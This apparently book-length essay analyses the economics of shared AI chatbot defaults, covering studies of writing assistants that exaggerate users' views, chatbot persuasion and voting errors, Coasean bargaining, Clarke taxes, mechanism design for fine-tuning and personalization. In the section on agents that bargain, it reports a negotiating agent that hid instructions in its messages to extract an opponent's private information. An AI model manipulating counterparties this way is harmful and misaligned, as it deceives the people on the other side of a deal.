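*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary writing help. British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions and then got a version from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own 63 per cent of the time. Other people then rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident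 and 3.7 points less angry. They also made the writers seem better educated and richer.

Writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, so part of this harm falls on them. But readers also get a wrong idea of how strongly other people hold their views. In a follow-up with 7,996 new readers, the AI versions were 1.4 points more persuasive than what people had written themselves. In another, readers entrusted the writers with an extra 1.6 pence out of 20.

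It is unclear whether this harms readers. The AI versions also seemed 23 points more informative, so readers may have had good reason to find them convincing. The extra persuasion was largest where the AI had most changed the impression a paragraph gave, but the researchers' measure of that change counts gains in clarity and information as well as exaggeration.

The study shows why a provider might leave the problem unfixed. The researchers cut the exaggeration of people's views by 55 per cent by generating several versions and picking the one closest to the writer's own stance. But writers preferred the AI version only 49 per cent of the time with this correction, compared with 59 per cent without it. The customer likes the uncorrected text better, and the reader, who may not be a customer, has no say. This has the structure of an externality if a reader's false impression counts as a harm.

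### Prose that grows more alike

The AI versions also resembled one another more than people's own paragraphs did. Readers' ratings of them varied less on 22 of the 29 qualities, from confidence to the writer's apparent income. The assistants helped weak writers most. Writers who had seemed least confident gained 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who had seemed most confident gained fewer than 3. All three models changed the writing in broadly the same ways, so choosing a different provider would not have preserved much variety.

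Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. They found that the suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western styles, both in what they wrote and in how they wrote it. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. The paper gives the example of an AI suggesting Sylvester Stallone as the writer's favourite celebrity.

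Much of this loss falls on the Indian writer, whose complaint is that the tool's default suits her less well. Other people lose only if enough writers change how they write. Readers may then find fewer essays that sound like their own region, and young writers may have fewer to learn from. An experiment with 118 people cannot show whether this is happening. Individual writers would find the loss hard to prevent, because each accepted suggestion reduces variety very little.

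People who write similarly may still hold different opinions. In *DeliberationBench*, people's views became slightly more spread out after they talked to a chatbot, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. The evidence that shared models make people's writing more alike is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make people's opinions more alike.

### From opinions to actions

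Users' changed views can harm a stranger through an election only if the users act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested a modest action, signing a petition. Chatbots urged British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signers had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

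The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Packing a conversation with facts was the best way to change opinions and the worst way to get signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The researchers compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between the two effects. Still, a 10-point change in opinion is not evidence of a 10-point change in votes.

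Signing a petition also takes very little effort, and participants were paid for their time. People vote weeks later, after hearing from campaigns, family and the news.

### Why shared errors add up

Small effects on individuals can still matter if they all go the same way. Suppose a million voters look up a ballot measure, and wrong information leads 2 per cent of them, or 20,000 people, to vote differently. If every voter used a separate source, and the sources erred in both directions equally often, the mistakes would mostly cancel, and the number of yes votes would typically change by only about 141. If everyone used one chatbot whose errors all favoured the same side, the number would change by 20,000, even though each voter's risk of being misled would be the same.

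The general formula for the typical change, measured as a standard deviation, is

s × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × r))

where *N* is the number of voters, *s* is the typical effect on one voter's choice (here 0.141, because most voters are unaffected) and *r* is the correlation between the effects on any two voters. With separate sources, *r* is 0. With the shared chatbot it is only 0.02, since two voters picked at random will rarely both be misled. A correlation that small would be almost invisible in a comparison of two users, but across a million voters it makes the result about 141 times as large.

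AP-NORC's figure of about 21 per cent would give roughly a million people in a state with 5 million voters, so by that figure the example is realistic in size. With Pew's 8 per cent, the shared chatbot would change 8,000 votes rather than 20,000. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the biased writing assistant, told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election. That is right for a very close race, but in most elections the margin is large enough that 20,000 votes would not change the result. The 2 per cent is also an assumption, and no experiment has measured it for the default of a chatbot in use.

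Having several chatbots would reduce the effect on votes if their errors were independent. With ten equally popular chatbots, each leaning one way or the other at random, the typical change would fall from 20,000 votes to about 6,300. Providers seem to differ on simple facts. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that a nonprofit tested seven chatbots in October 2026 and found that errors depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the test may have bypassed Claude's safeguards, but the nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the ordinary website. There is less reason to expect errors in framing and style to cancel out, because the six models in *DeliberationBench* moved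 people in much the same way, and so did the three writing assistants.

A large newspaper also spreads the same error to all its readers. But they usually know its politics and can take them into account, while most users of the biased writing assistant thought it was balanced.

A provider can correct a shared error for everyone at once. In the nonprofit's test, Claude gave voters in Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. A person who believed them could lose her vote, and her candidate could lose it too. Nobody wants that default, just as nobody wanted the fifty drivers on the same road, and the right date is easy to look up. Claude's summary of the California measure has no replacement that everyone would accept. If Anthropic rewrote it to stress big money, it would move the same voters the other way, and the people who preferred the first version would have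 grounds to complain.

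## Bargaining over a default and putting a price on it

However a provider sets a contested default, some people lose, and they could offer the other side money to accept a different one. Coase (1960) showed in *The Problem of Social Cost* that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who has which rights, people end up with the most valuable arrangement, and it is the same one whichever side has to pay.

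### Cattle, crops and a frank chatbot

Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's farm. One steer destroys a ton of crops a year, a second destroys 2 more tons and a third another 3. Each ton sells for 1 dollar. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, a third steer costs him an extra 3 dollars a year. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to 3 dollars a year to keep only two, and he gives up that money by keeping the third. In both cases he keeps a third steer only if it earns him more than 3 dollars a year after his other expenses, so the herd is the same size.

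The same reasoning applies to Maya, Tom and Lena. The frank default is worth 6 dollars a month to Maya, and it costs Tom 3 and Lena 2. An *entitlement* is the starting right to have the default one way, which others would have to buy out. The table shows what happens under three different entitlements, with gains and losses in dollars a month compared with the reserved default:

| Who starts with the right | Deal | Default | Maya | Tom | Lena | Provider |
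|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom and Lena, to the reserved default | Maya pays them 5 | Frank | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maya, to the frank default | None | Frank | +6 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| The provider, which sells to the highest bidder | Maya pays the provider 5 | Frank | +1 | −3 | −2 | +5 |

In the first row, Maya can compensate Tom and Lena and still gain a dollar. In the second, Tom and Lena would have to pay Maya at least 6 dollars to give up the frank default, but the change is worth only 5 dollars to them together. In the third, Tom and Lena bid up to 5 dollars, so Maya has to pay the provider just over 5. The payments differ, but in every row the default is frank and the total gain is 1 dollar.

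A bargain can also change what the injured party does. Coase's farmer makes a profit of 2 dollars on land where the cattle do 3 dollars' worth of damage. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he can pay the farmer between 2 and 3 dollars to leave the land unplanted, and both are better off. Similarly, if another chatbot would be worth only 2 dollars a month less to Tom, Maya could pay him 2 dollars a month to switch instead of 3 to put up with blunt answers.

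Coase admitted that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to get a bigger payment for reducing it. He thought such manoeuvres came before the agreement and did not affect the final size of the herd. They are easier when people bargain over a chatbot's default, because someone can pretend to prefer frank answers without the expense of feeding extra cattle.

### When the starting point decides the result

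The amount of money Maya has differs by 5 dollars between the first two rows, and that difference can change the default. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) points out that a right to make noise makes the noisy person richer and the lover of silence poorer, and that what people will pay depends on how rich they are.

Suppose Lena has little money. She could pay at most 2 dollars a month for a reserved default, but if she already had a right to one, she would not sell it for less than 4. If Tom and Lena start with the right, Maya would have to pay them 3 + 4 = 7 dollars, which is more than the frank default is worth to her. If Maya starts with the right, Tom and Lena can still offer only 3 + 2 = 5, which is too little for her to accept. The default now stays wherever it began. Both results are efficient in the economist's sense, because no further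 trade would benefit everyone, so the provider cannot use efficiency to choose between them.

The provider also has to choose a default. Calabresi and Melamed make a similar point about noise and silence, that people have to start with a right to one or the other.

### A million of each

Suppose a million people feel as Maya does, a million as Tom does and a million as Lena does. The frank default is worth 6 million dollars a month to the first group and costs the other two groups 5 million. A gain is still possible, but the users are unlikely to get it by bargaining.

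No user owns the default, so users have nothing to sell one another. If the first group paid off the other two, the provider could still change the setting a month later, since only the provider can deliver what the group paid for. Coase noted that without settled rights, a market has nothing to transfer.

Suppose the provider commits to keeping the reserved default until everyone agrees to change it. The first group then has to raise 5 million dollars. A member can *free ride* by paying nothing and still get the same frank answers, as long as the others pay. If more than a sixth of the group do this, the rest cannot raise the money even if each pays the full 6 dollars.

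On the other side, each of the 2 million sellers has a veto and can *hold out* for more than their real loss to try to get a share of the gain. If they ask for an average of 50 cents too much, none of the $1 million gain is left.

Calabresi and Melamed illustrate both problems with the example of a town that wants a park. Each of the 100,000 townspeople values the park at 100 dollars, and each of the 1,000 landowners would sell their plot for 8,000 dollars. The park is worth 10 million dollars to the town and the land would cost 8 million, but the town may still never get it.

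Even honest users would have to find one another, agree on terms, draw up a contract and check that everybody kept to it. Coase first set these *transaction costs* aside, then brought them back, calling their absence a very unrealistic assumption. If they came to 34 cents a month for each of the 3 million users, they would exceed the gain.

Coase saw that putting everything under a single owner is one way round this. A landowner who raises both cattle and crops has no one to bargain with, so he decides how to use each field by looking at the return on the whole estate. A chatbot provider is in much the same position, since it can change a default for a billion people without asking any of them. But the provider keeps only what its customers pay, whereas the landowner keeps the full value of his meat and crops. This leads the provider to favour the customers who are closest to leaving, as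 discussed earlier under product choice.

### Consent, compensation or no sale

If users did have a right to a particular default, somebody would have to decide how strongly to protect it. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three kinds of protection:

- Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price the holder accepts.
- Under a *liability rule*, others may override the right if they pay a value that a court or some other body sets.
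- Under an *inalienability rule*, the holder may not sell the right at all.

The bargains so far all assumed a property rule, which gives holdouts their power. A liability rule removes that power by allowing a change without everyone's consent, provided those it harms are compensated. Governments apply such a rule when they compulsorily buy land for a road, and courts apply one after accidents, since no driver could negotiate in advance with everyone he might injure. A provider could likewise switch to the frank default and credit each person made worse off with 2.50 dollars a month.

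Paying each of them 2.50 dollars would underpay Tom by 50 cents and overpay Lena by the same amount, which may be tolerable. The more serious problem is that nobody can see who prefers what, so the million people who love blunt criticism could also collect 2.50 dollars by saying they hate it. Coase also pointed out that if the cattle-raiser has to compensate the farmer and the two cannot make deals, the farmer will keep planting land that the cattle are bound to trample. Similarly, Tom has less reason to look for a chatbot that suits him better if he is compensated.

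Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for forbidding a sale. One is that it harms too many outsiders to compensate. OpenAI's root-level prohibition on helping to build a bomb fits this reason well, because the people at risk are not party to any deal between OpenAI and a customer. Another is that no acceptable measure of the harm exists. They call the harms that meddlesome preferences create *moralisms*, and say the state must either ignore them or, if it considers them serious enough, ban the transaction. Ruth's objection to Dan's jokes is a moralism, so on their view it is poorly suited to compensation.

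A third reason is that people may want protection from their own later choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A user who knows she enjoys flattery might prefer a default she could not change on a bad day.

### Agents that bargain for their users

Some people expect AI to remove most of these obstacles. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them in a split second. For example, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child sets a price for diesel lorries to use their street, and a lorry's agent pays it or finds another route. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. ARIA, a British government research agency, likewise writes that AI is "collapsing" transaction costs.

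Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, are more cautious. They expect agents to lower the transaction costs of searching, communicating and drawing up contracts, but also to create new congestion and make prices harder to compare. They leave the net effect on welfare to future research. Rothschild's comment on their work, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, adds that large platforms could hold on to their customers by keeping outside agents from communicating freely with one another. A chatbot provider would be well placed to do this if its users' agents ran on its own models.

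AI agents can already haggle on people's behalf. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. Some employees unknowingly had a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. Opus agents got an average of $3.64 more for the same item, yet both groups rated their deals as equally fair, at about 4 on a 7-point scale. In a second trial, in which 201 employees swapped books, a stronger model raised an agent's score by 0.12 points, while instructions to be ruthless raised it by only 0.02.

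People with weaker agents may therefore lose without noticing. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School studied more than 180,000 negotiations between agents and found that one of the most successful agents hid instructions in its messages to make its opponent reveal private information. According to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, she thinks agents could bring expert negotiation to people who could never afford it, but warns that inequality will grow if mainly wealthy users get the best models.

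All these trials involved things that one side could hand to the other. A shared default is harder to bargain over because the effort of negotiating is only part of the problem. An agent loyal to one of the million people who want frankness would keep her money, since she gets frank answers whether or not she pays. An agent loyal to Tom would hold out for a larger payment. Faster negotiation removes neither incentive, and a more capable agent may be better at both avoiding payment and holding out.

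Krier proposes a remedy for holdouts. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept. Software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same price, which is meant to stop people from gaining by padding their numbers. For the chatbot, the price would have to be at least 3 dollars, or Tom would refuse. Lena would get 3 as well, so Maya would owe 6, her entire gain. Tom could also still gain by padding. If the frank default were worth 8 dollars to Maya, he could enter 3.90 and get it, because his entry sets the price. Krier would also charge people a percentage of whatever they claim, which discourages padding, but this is a tax and needs someone with the power to collect it.

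Better software is unlikely to remove this problem entirely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and cannot be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of market designs, concludes that similar results recur in markets with AI agents, and that a designer can only choose where the loss falls and whether people can see it.

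Krier sets other limits on his proposal. Somebody has to decide who starts with which right, and he would leave that to existing law and democratic politics. A poor farmer may sell the right to pollute his land at a low price because he needs the cash. People also tend to demand far more for something they have than they would pay to get it, so whoever starts with a right tends to keep it. Courts have to enforce the contracts. And some risks, such as an engineered pathogen, should not be bargained over, especially with someone who intends to release it.

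He would also settle some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of money. But a few paragraphs later he calls a dispute over an ugly building in a residential area "a simple matter of economics". The choice of method would decide Maya's case, because the frank default wins if the three users bid and loses by two to one if they vote.

### The wrong people at the table

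Bargaining can also fail because the people who bear the cost are outside the negotiation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes an industry in which firms replace workers with AI. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts every firm that sells to them.

Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and each layoff removes 100 dollars of spending on its products. The firm that makes the layoff loses 10 dollars of sales, and its rivals together lose 90. The firm will replace a worker if doing so saves more than 10 dollars, but the firms as a group lose if the saving is less than 100.

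A worker with a brilliant bargaining agent might win a severance payment, which would reduce layoffs and replace some of the lost spending. But the worker has no reason to bargain on behalf of the nine rival firms, which take no part in the negotiation. The firms could instead bargain with one another. Five firms acting together would take only half the lost spending into account, so all ten would have to join to take all of it into account. Each firm would then gain by secretly breaking the agreement, and the others could not easily see how much it had automated.

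Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs, because the firms would break their promises even if negotiation were free. That conclusion depends partly on how transaction costs are defined. Coase included the cost of checking that people keep to a contract, and if firms could observe automation and enforce an agreement at little cost, all ten would have reason to sign. Their argument about the missing parties does not depend on the definition.

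Bargaining between a customer and a provider can leave out people who are affected by a chatbot but do not use it. If the two bargained over the writing assistants that Röttger and colleagues tested, they would readily agree to keep the exaggeration, because customers preferred it. The misled reader would take no part in the bargain and might never find out about it.

### Pigou's tax

A tax does not need everybody's agreement. In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed charging whoever causes a harm an amount equal to the harm. Friedman's *Implications of Coase for Law* gives the example of a steel producer that emits ten pounds of sulphur dioxide with each ton of steel, which does 100 dollars' worth of damage downwind. A tax of 10 dollars a pound makes the producer pay for that damage. If a filter can remove a pound for 6 dollars, the producer will install it. If removing the next pound would cost 14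 dollars, the producer will pay the tax instead, which is the better result because removing that pound would cost more than the damage it does.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would deal with layoffs through a tax. In the ten-firm example, the tax would be 90 dollars for each automated job, which is the part of the loss that falls on rivals. Unlike the rivals, a tax office can demand to see payroll records.

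The congestion toll on a busy chatbot is a Pigouvian tax too. A similar charge on Maya's messages would not help Tom, because she affects him through the provider, which counts her preference when it chooses the default.

### The Clarke tax

It is possible to put a price on that as well. The economist Edward Clarke proposed the method in 1971. Everyone reports what each option is worth to them, and whoever is in charge picks the option with the highest total. Each person then pays

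(the others' total under the option they would have got without you) − (the others' total under the option chosen)

Without Maya, the default would be reserved, which counts as 0 for both Tom and Lena. With her, it is frank, which is worth −5 to them, so she pays 0 − (−5) = 5 dollars.

The frank default is worth 6 − 2 = 4 dollars to Maya and Lena together. It would be the choice with or without Tom, so he pays 4 − 4 = 0. Lena's report doesn't change the choice either, so she also pays nothing.

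Under the tax, no one gains by misreporting their value. Maya's payment depends only on what the others report, so she cannot reduce it by understating her own value. If the frank default were worth only 4 dollars to her, she could get it by claiming 6, but she would pay 5 dollars for something worth 4. Tom could get the reserved default by claiming a loss of more than 4 dollars, but he would then owe 4 dollars to avoid a loss of 3.

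This works only if the money goes to someone outside the group. If Tom and Lena received Maya's 5 dollars, Lena could raise the payment to 5.90 by claiming a loss of 2.90. So the provider or a charity keeps the money, and Tom and Lena get nothing. The sums are the same as when the provider sold the default to the highest bidder. Maya is a dollar better off than under the reserved default, Tom and Lena are 5 dollars worse off, and the three together are 4 dollars worse off than if the provider had never asked.

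The Clarke tax is also easy to defeat by collusion. If Tom and Lena each claim a loss of 7 dollars, the default will be reserved. Neither claim changes the outcome, because the other alone outweighs Maya's 6 dollars, so neither Tom nor Lena pays anything.

With a million people of each type, the frank default wins by a million dollars. Hardly any single person's report could change that, and everybody's tax is zero. An organised group could still reverse the result. If 200,000 of the people who feel as Tom does each overstated their loss by 6 dollars, the reserved default would win by 200,000 dollars, and none of them would be individually decisive or owe any tax.

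Maya owes 5 dollars even though her conversations do not affect Tom or Lena, because a disagreement over the default is enough to trigger the tax. The tax is meant to get people to tell the truth about what they want. It equals her participation externality when the provider maximizes total value, and neither amount is evidence that she has behaved badly or should do less of anything.

### Payments for training a shared model

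*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts this device to the training of AI models. In the paper's setting, a company *fine-tunes* one model (trains an existing model further) for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and how much it values each possible answer. The company then looks for the model with the highest total value to the groups, after subtracting a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

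If nobody pays, the groups have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a hospital values three kinds of answer at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the values must add up to 1. It can pull the model towards its favourite by reporting 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Sun and colleagues prove that a group that places some value on every answer, but not equally, can always gain by misreporting in this way, whatever the others report.

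The payment rule is the Clarke tax with the penalty included. Each group pays the others' total under a model trained without that group, minus their total under the model trained with it. Each group then does best by reporting its size and values truthfully. If the company's estimate of each value may be wrong by up to *e*, a group with *w* members can gain at most 2*we* by lying.

Sun and colleagues also prove that no group pays more than the resulting model is worth to it. This guarantee is limited because their model assumes an answer can never have negative value, and they compare the result with having no model at all, not with a default the group preferred. The rule would not protect someone like Tom from a change he dislikes.

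The experiments tested the payment rule on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. In one test, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. In a second, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted good ones. Without payments, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or its differences from the other group. With payments, honesty gave the best result in every case. But the groups were simulated, and the candidate models were blends of models trained on one goal each, so the tests do not show whether real customers would understand the rule or accept the bills.

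The rule is also expensive to apply, since ten hospitals would require ten extra training runs, each leaving out one hospital. The company could instead use models saved partway through the main run, which adds no cost but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Or it could stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the company owing money to some groups. The rule also does not fit training methods that prioritize the worst-off group instead of adding up everyone's value.

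Sun and colleagues mention auctions in which advertisers influence a model's text, and a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that changes the training objective so that honesty is approximately the best strategy. The 2026 study by Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices between chatbot answers to estimate how much one person costs another, which is the basis for Clarke-style charges. The estimates were unreliable, so charges based on them would be partly noise.

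A payment rule like this could suit ten hospitals that know they share a model and have already agreed to split the cost. It is much less suitable for a public chatbot, where most users have never rated an answer and anyone can open a second account.

### Taxing AI companies

Governments are more likely to tax companies than individual preferences. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They give three reasons for such taxes: to discourage harm, to spread AI's costs and gains more evenly, and to pay for oversight.

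Only the first is Pigou's, and it requires something to measure. Utilities already record electricity and water use, though it is hard to tell how much of that use is for AI. Misinformation is much harder to tax, because the harm is spread thinly and is hard to trace to a particular answer. Faivre and Cen think that harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may not be suitable for taxation at all, because a company could treat the tax as a fee and carry on.

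Faivre and Cen's list of harms doesn't include disagreements about how a chatbot should behave, but a tax on something else can still change a default. They expect that a tax on AI's electricity use might lead developers to make models give shorter answers. Users who like long answers would then lose something, but it would be a mistake to blame the users who like short ones.

For most channels, then, the choice between bargaining and pricing depends on who can be brought into the deal and what the provider can measure:

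| Channel | Bargaining | Pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | Works for swapping places in a queue, which concerns two people. Fails for general delays, which fall on thousands of strangers | Works. The provider can count requests and charge for the delay they cause |
| Training on pooled feedback | Fails. Nobody knows whose ratings changed their answers | Possible for a few known customers. Weak for the public, because each person's effect is tiny and hard to estimate |
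| Blanket restrictions | Fails with misusers, who hide. Can work between a refused user and the provider | Works as a fee for checking legitimate users. A charge on misuse fails if the provider cannot detect it |
| Product choice | Can work. Admirers of a version can pay to keep it, and the provider can exclude those who do not pay | Works if the provider can charge close to what the version is worth |
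| Influence on beliefs and writing | Fails. Voters and readers take no part in the conversation | Mostly fails. There is no agreed measure of the harm |
| Objection to other people's use | Can work between two people. Fails with millions, because of free riding and holding out | Disputed. Any price treats disapproval as damage |
| Pure disagreement | Works for three users. Fails for millions, who own nothing they could trade | The Clarke tax can reveal which default people value more, but there is no harmful act for it to reduce |

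## Separate settings and separate models

Bargains, taxes and votes all produce one default for everyone. Separation lets Maya have frank criticism while Tom and Lena get the reserved kind. If separation cost nothing, the three would gain 6 dollars a month compared with a reserved default for everyone, whereas a fixed frank default would gain them only 1 dollar.

The methods differ in how much of the model they separate:

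| Method | What becomes separate | What users still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Tone, length and anything else the rules let users change | Weights, fixed rules, machines | A few minutes of the user's time |
| Personality preset | Style | Weights, fixed rules, machines | A few clicks |
| Memory | Whatever the system learns about the user | Weights, fixed rules, machines | Machine time and privacy |
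| Small additions to the weights | Part of what the model has learned | The main weights, machines | Data, training and testing for each addition |
| Regional version | Defaults in different countries | Everything within a country | At most, another model to train and run |
| A model you run yourself | Instructions, updates, machines | The published weights, until you retrain them | A computer, upkeep and often a weaker model |

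### Settings on a shared model

ChatGPT's custom instructions are free on every plan, according to Infobae's *Ahorra tiempo en ChatGPT* (2026). Users get two fields of up to 1,500 characters each, one about themselves and one about how ChatGPT should answer. Maya could ask for blunt criticism once in the second field, and OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) says the request would apply to her new conversations.

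A preset saves Maya from writing her own instructions. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* listed six alternatives to the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI recommends Candid for when "sugarcoating would get in the way", which suits Maya, and Dan might enjoy Cynical. The presets do not change ChatGPT's abilities or safety rules. Since they run on the same weights, training for one can affect the others, as happened when the Nerdy personality's mentions of goblins spread beyond it.

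Memory requires even less effort. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* explains that ChatGPT now combines information from many conversations in the background and writes a summary that the user can read and correct. OpenAI released this version first to paying subscribers in the United States. Infobae reported that free accounts had to wait until the company had enough computing capacity. Memory therefore competes for the same machines that produce everybody's answers. A saved preference for serious replies may also override the personality a user has deliberately picked.

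### Separate weights

Instructions work well for style but struggle to change how a model reasons, argues Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. An *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers trained for one user or group, can go deeper. In the common method known as LoRA, the provider leaves a table of weights *W* alone and adds the product of two thin tables:

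W + B × A

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. Gârbacea cites a system that served thousands of adapters from a single chip.

Training a model on one person's preferences can damage abilities that person never asked to change. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training reward models, which score answers, on individual preferences. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled preferences failed one simulated user, who agreed with the majority only a third of the time, while an individual model learned that user's tastes. But individual training lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20 per cent. Where people mostly agreed, it brought little gain and did little damage. The experiments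 used a small model from 2023 and mostly simulated users, so the 20 per cent figure is a poor guide to current models.

A regional version can be a set of instructions, an adapter or a whole model for one country. Some governments demand such versions, and providers already vary their products by country, as OpenAI did with its memory feature. However, a regional default does not help people who disagree with their neighbours.

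Running a model yourself separates you most from other users and the provider. In November 2026 Willison wrote about using Qwen 3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on his laptop. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 13.5 gigabytes. Nobody else's requests slow it down, and no provider can retire it. The owner still starts with the behavior its developer trained into it. *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*, an article on the technology site The Decoder, notes that smaller models are generally more error-prone, so running one yourself may mean getting worse answers.

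### What a changeable default costs

A user who dislikes a default can put up with it or change it. If the default costs her *d* and changing it costs *s*, a well-informed user loses only the smaller of the two:

loss = min(d, s)

However much she dislikes the default, then, it costs her no more than the switching cost. If switching costs 1 dollar a month, the three users' gains and losses are:

| Default | Maya | Tom | Lena | Total |
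|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved, changeable | +5 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Frank, changeable | +6 | −1 | −1 | +4 |
| Frank, fixed | +6 | −3 | −2 | +1 |

The frank default is better when nobody can change it, because Maya cares most. Letting everybody switch makes the reserved default better, because only Maya has to switch, as long as switching costs no more than 5 dollars.

The formula assumes that the user knows about the setting, that it does what she wants, and that she uses it.

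### Why the default still matters

People often don't get round to switching. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran an experiment on search engines, with 2,354 American desktop users according to their summary in ProMarket. When the researchers simply asked Google users to choose an engine, only 1.1 per cent switched, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Google Dominates the Search Engine Market*. When they offered people 10 dollars to use Bing for a short time, 58 per cent accepted, and 33 per cent of those kept using it afterwards.

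Allcott and colleagues also made Bing the default for some Google users, and many of them never switched back. They think inattention explains this, and estimate that Bing's market share would double without such obstacles to choice. The 1.1 per cent may therefore reflect more than a preference for Google.

ChatGPT users have behaved similarly with models. According to Sam Altman, 7 per cent of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1 per cent of free users used a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5. Those shares rose to 24 and 7 per cent after ChatGPT began choosing models automatically, and The Decoder attributes the rise to that change. Some people had probably avoided reasoning models because they were slower. OpenAI later withdrew automatic routing from free and Go users, saying that these users preferred the ordinary chat experience. People may change a tone setting more readily than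 they switch models.

Inattention can undo the advantage of the reserved default. Take a million people like each of the three users, and let *q* be the share in each group who would ever change a setting. For every trio, the average total is

reserved: 5q

frank: 1 + 3q

The two defaults are worth the same when half the people would switch. If only a tenth would, the reserved default is worth $0.50 per trio and the frank one $1.30. A provider that expects few people to change the settings should therefore choose the default almost as if it were fixed.

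Even among attentive users, the work of switching away from defaults is unequal. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that minorities may need to adapt a system more than others do. A default that suits the majority keeps the total work of switching low, but the same people have to do that work again and again.

Better menus may not help much. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the search study, found that exposing people to another engine reduced Google's share more than requiring them to choose an engine. A chatbot provider could similarly show Maya a blunt answer next to a gentle one.

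OpenAI has also made the default itself more personal. In May 2026 it gave all users a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and began offering more personalised answers to Plus and Pro subscribers, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports. Personalisation saves people the trouble of switching, but they depend on OpenAI to guess correctly what they want.

### Competition between providers with their own aims

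A provider may have reasons not to serve each user well. For example, a drug company's medical chatbot may favour the company's own products. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study whether competition can correct this.

In their model, each provider first commits to a rule for how its chatbot will converse. Users then choose a provider, talk to its chatbot and act, for example by choosing a drug. A user's payoff depends on her own action and on facts that the providers may know better. A provider's payoff depends on what all the users do. In the *personalised game*, a provider can follow a different rule for each user. In the *anonymous game*, it follows one public rule for all users.

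Let Fⱼᵢ stand for how much provider *j* likes what user *i* does. *Weak Market Alignment* requires, approximately, that

provider j's payoff = λⱼ₁Fⱼ₁ + … + λⱼₙFⱼₙ + a constant

user i's payoff = w₁ᵢF₁ᵢ + … + wₖᵢFₖᵢ + a constant

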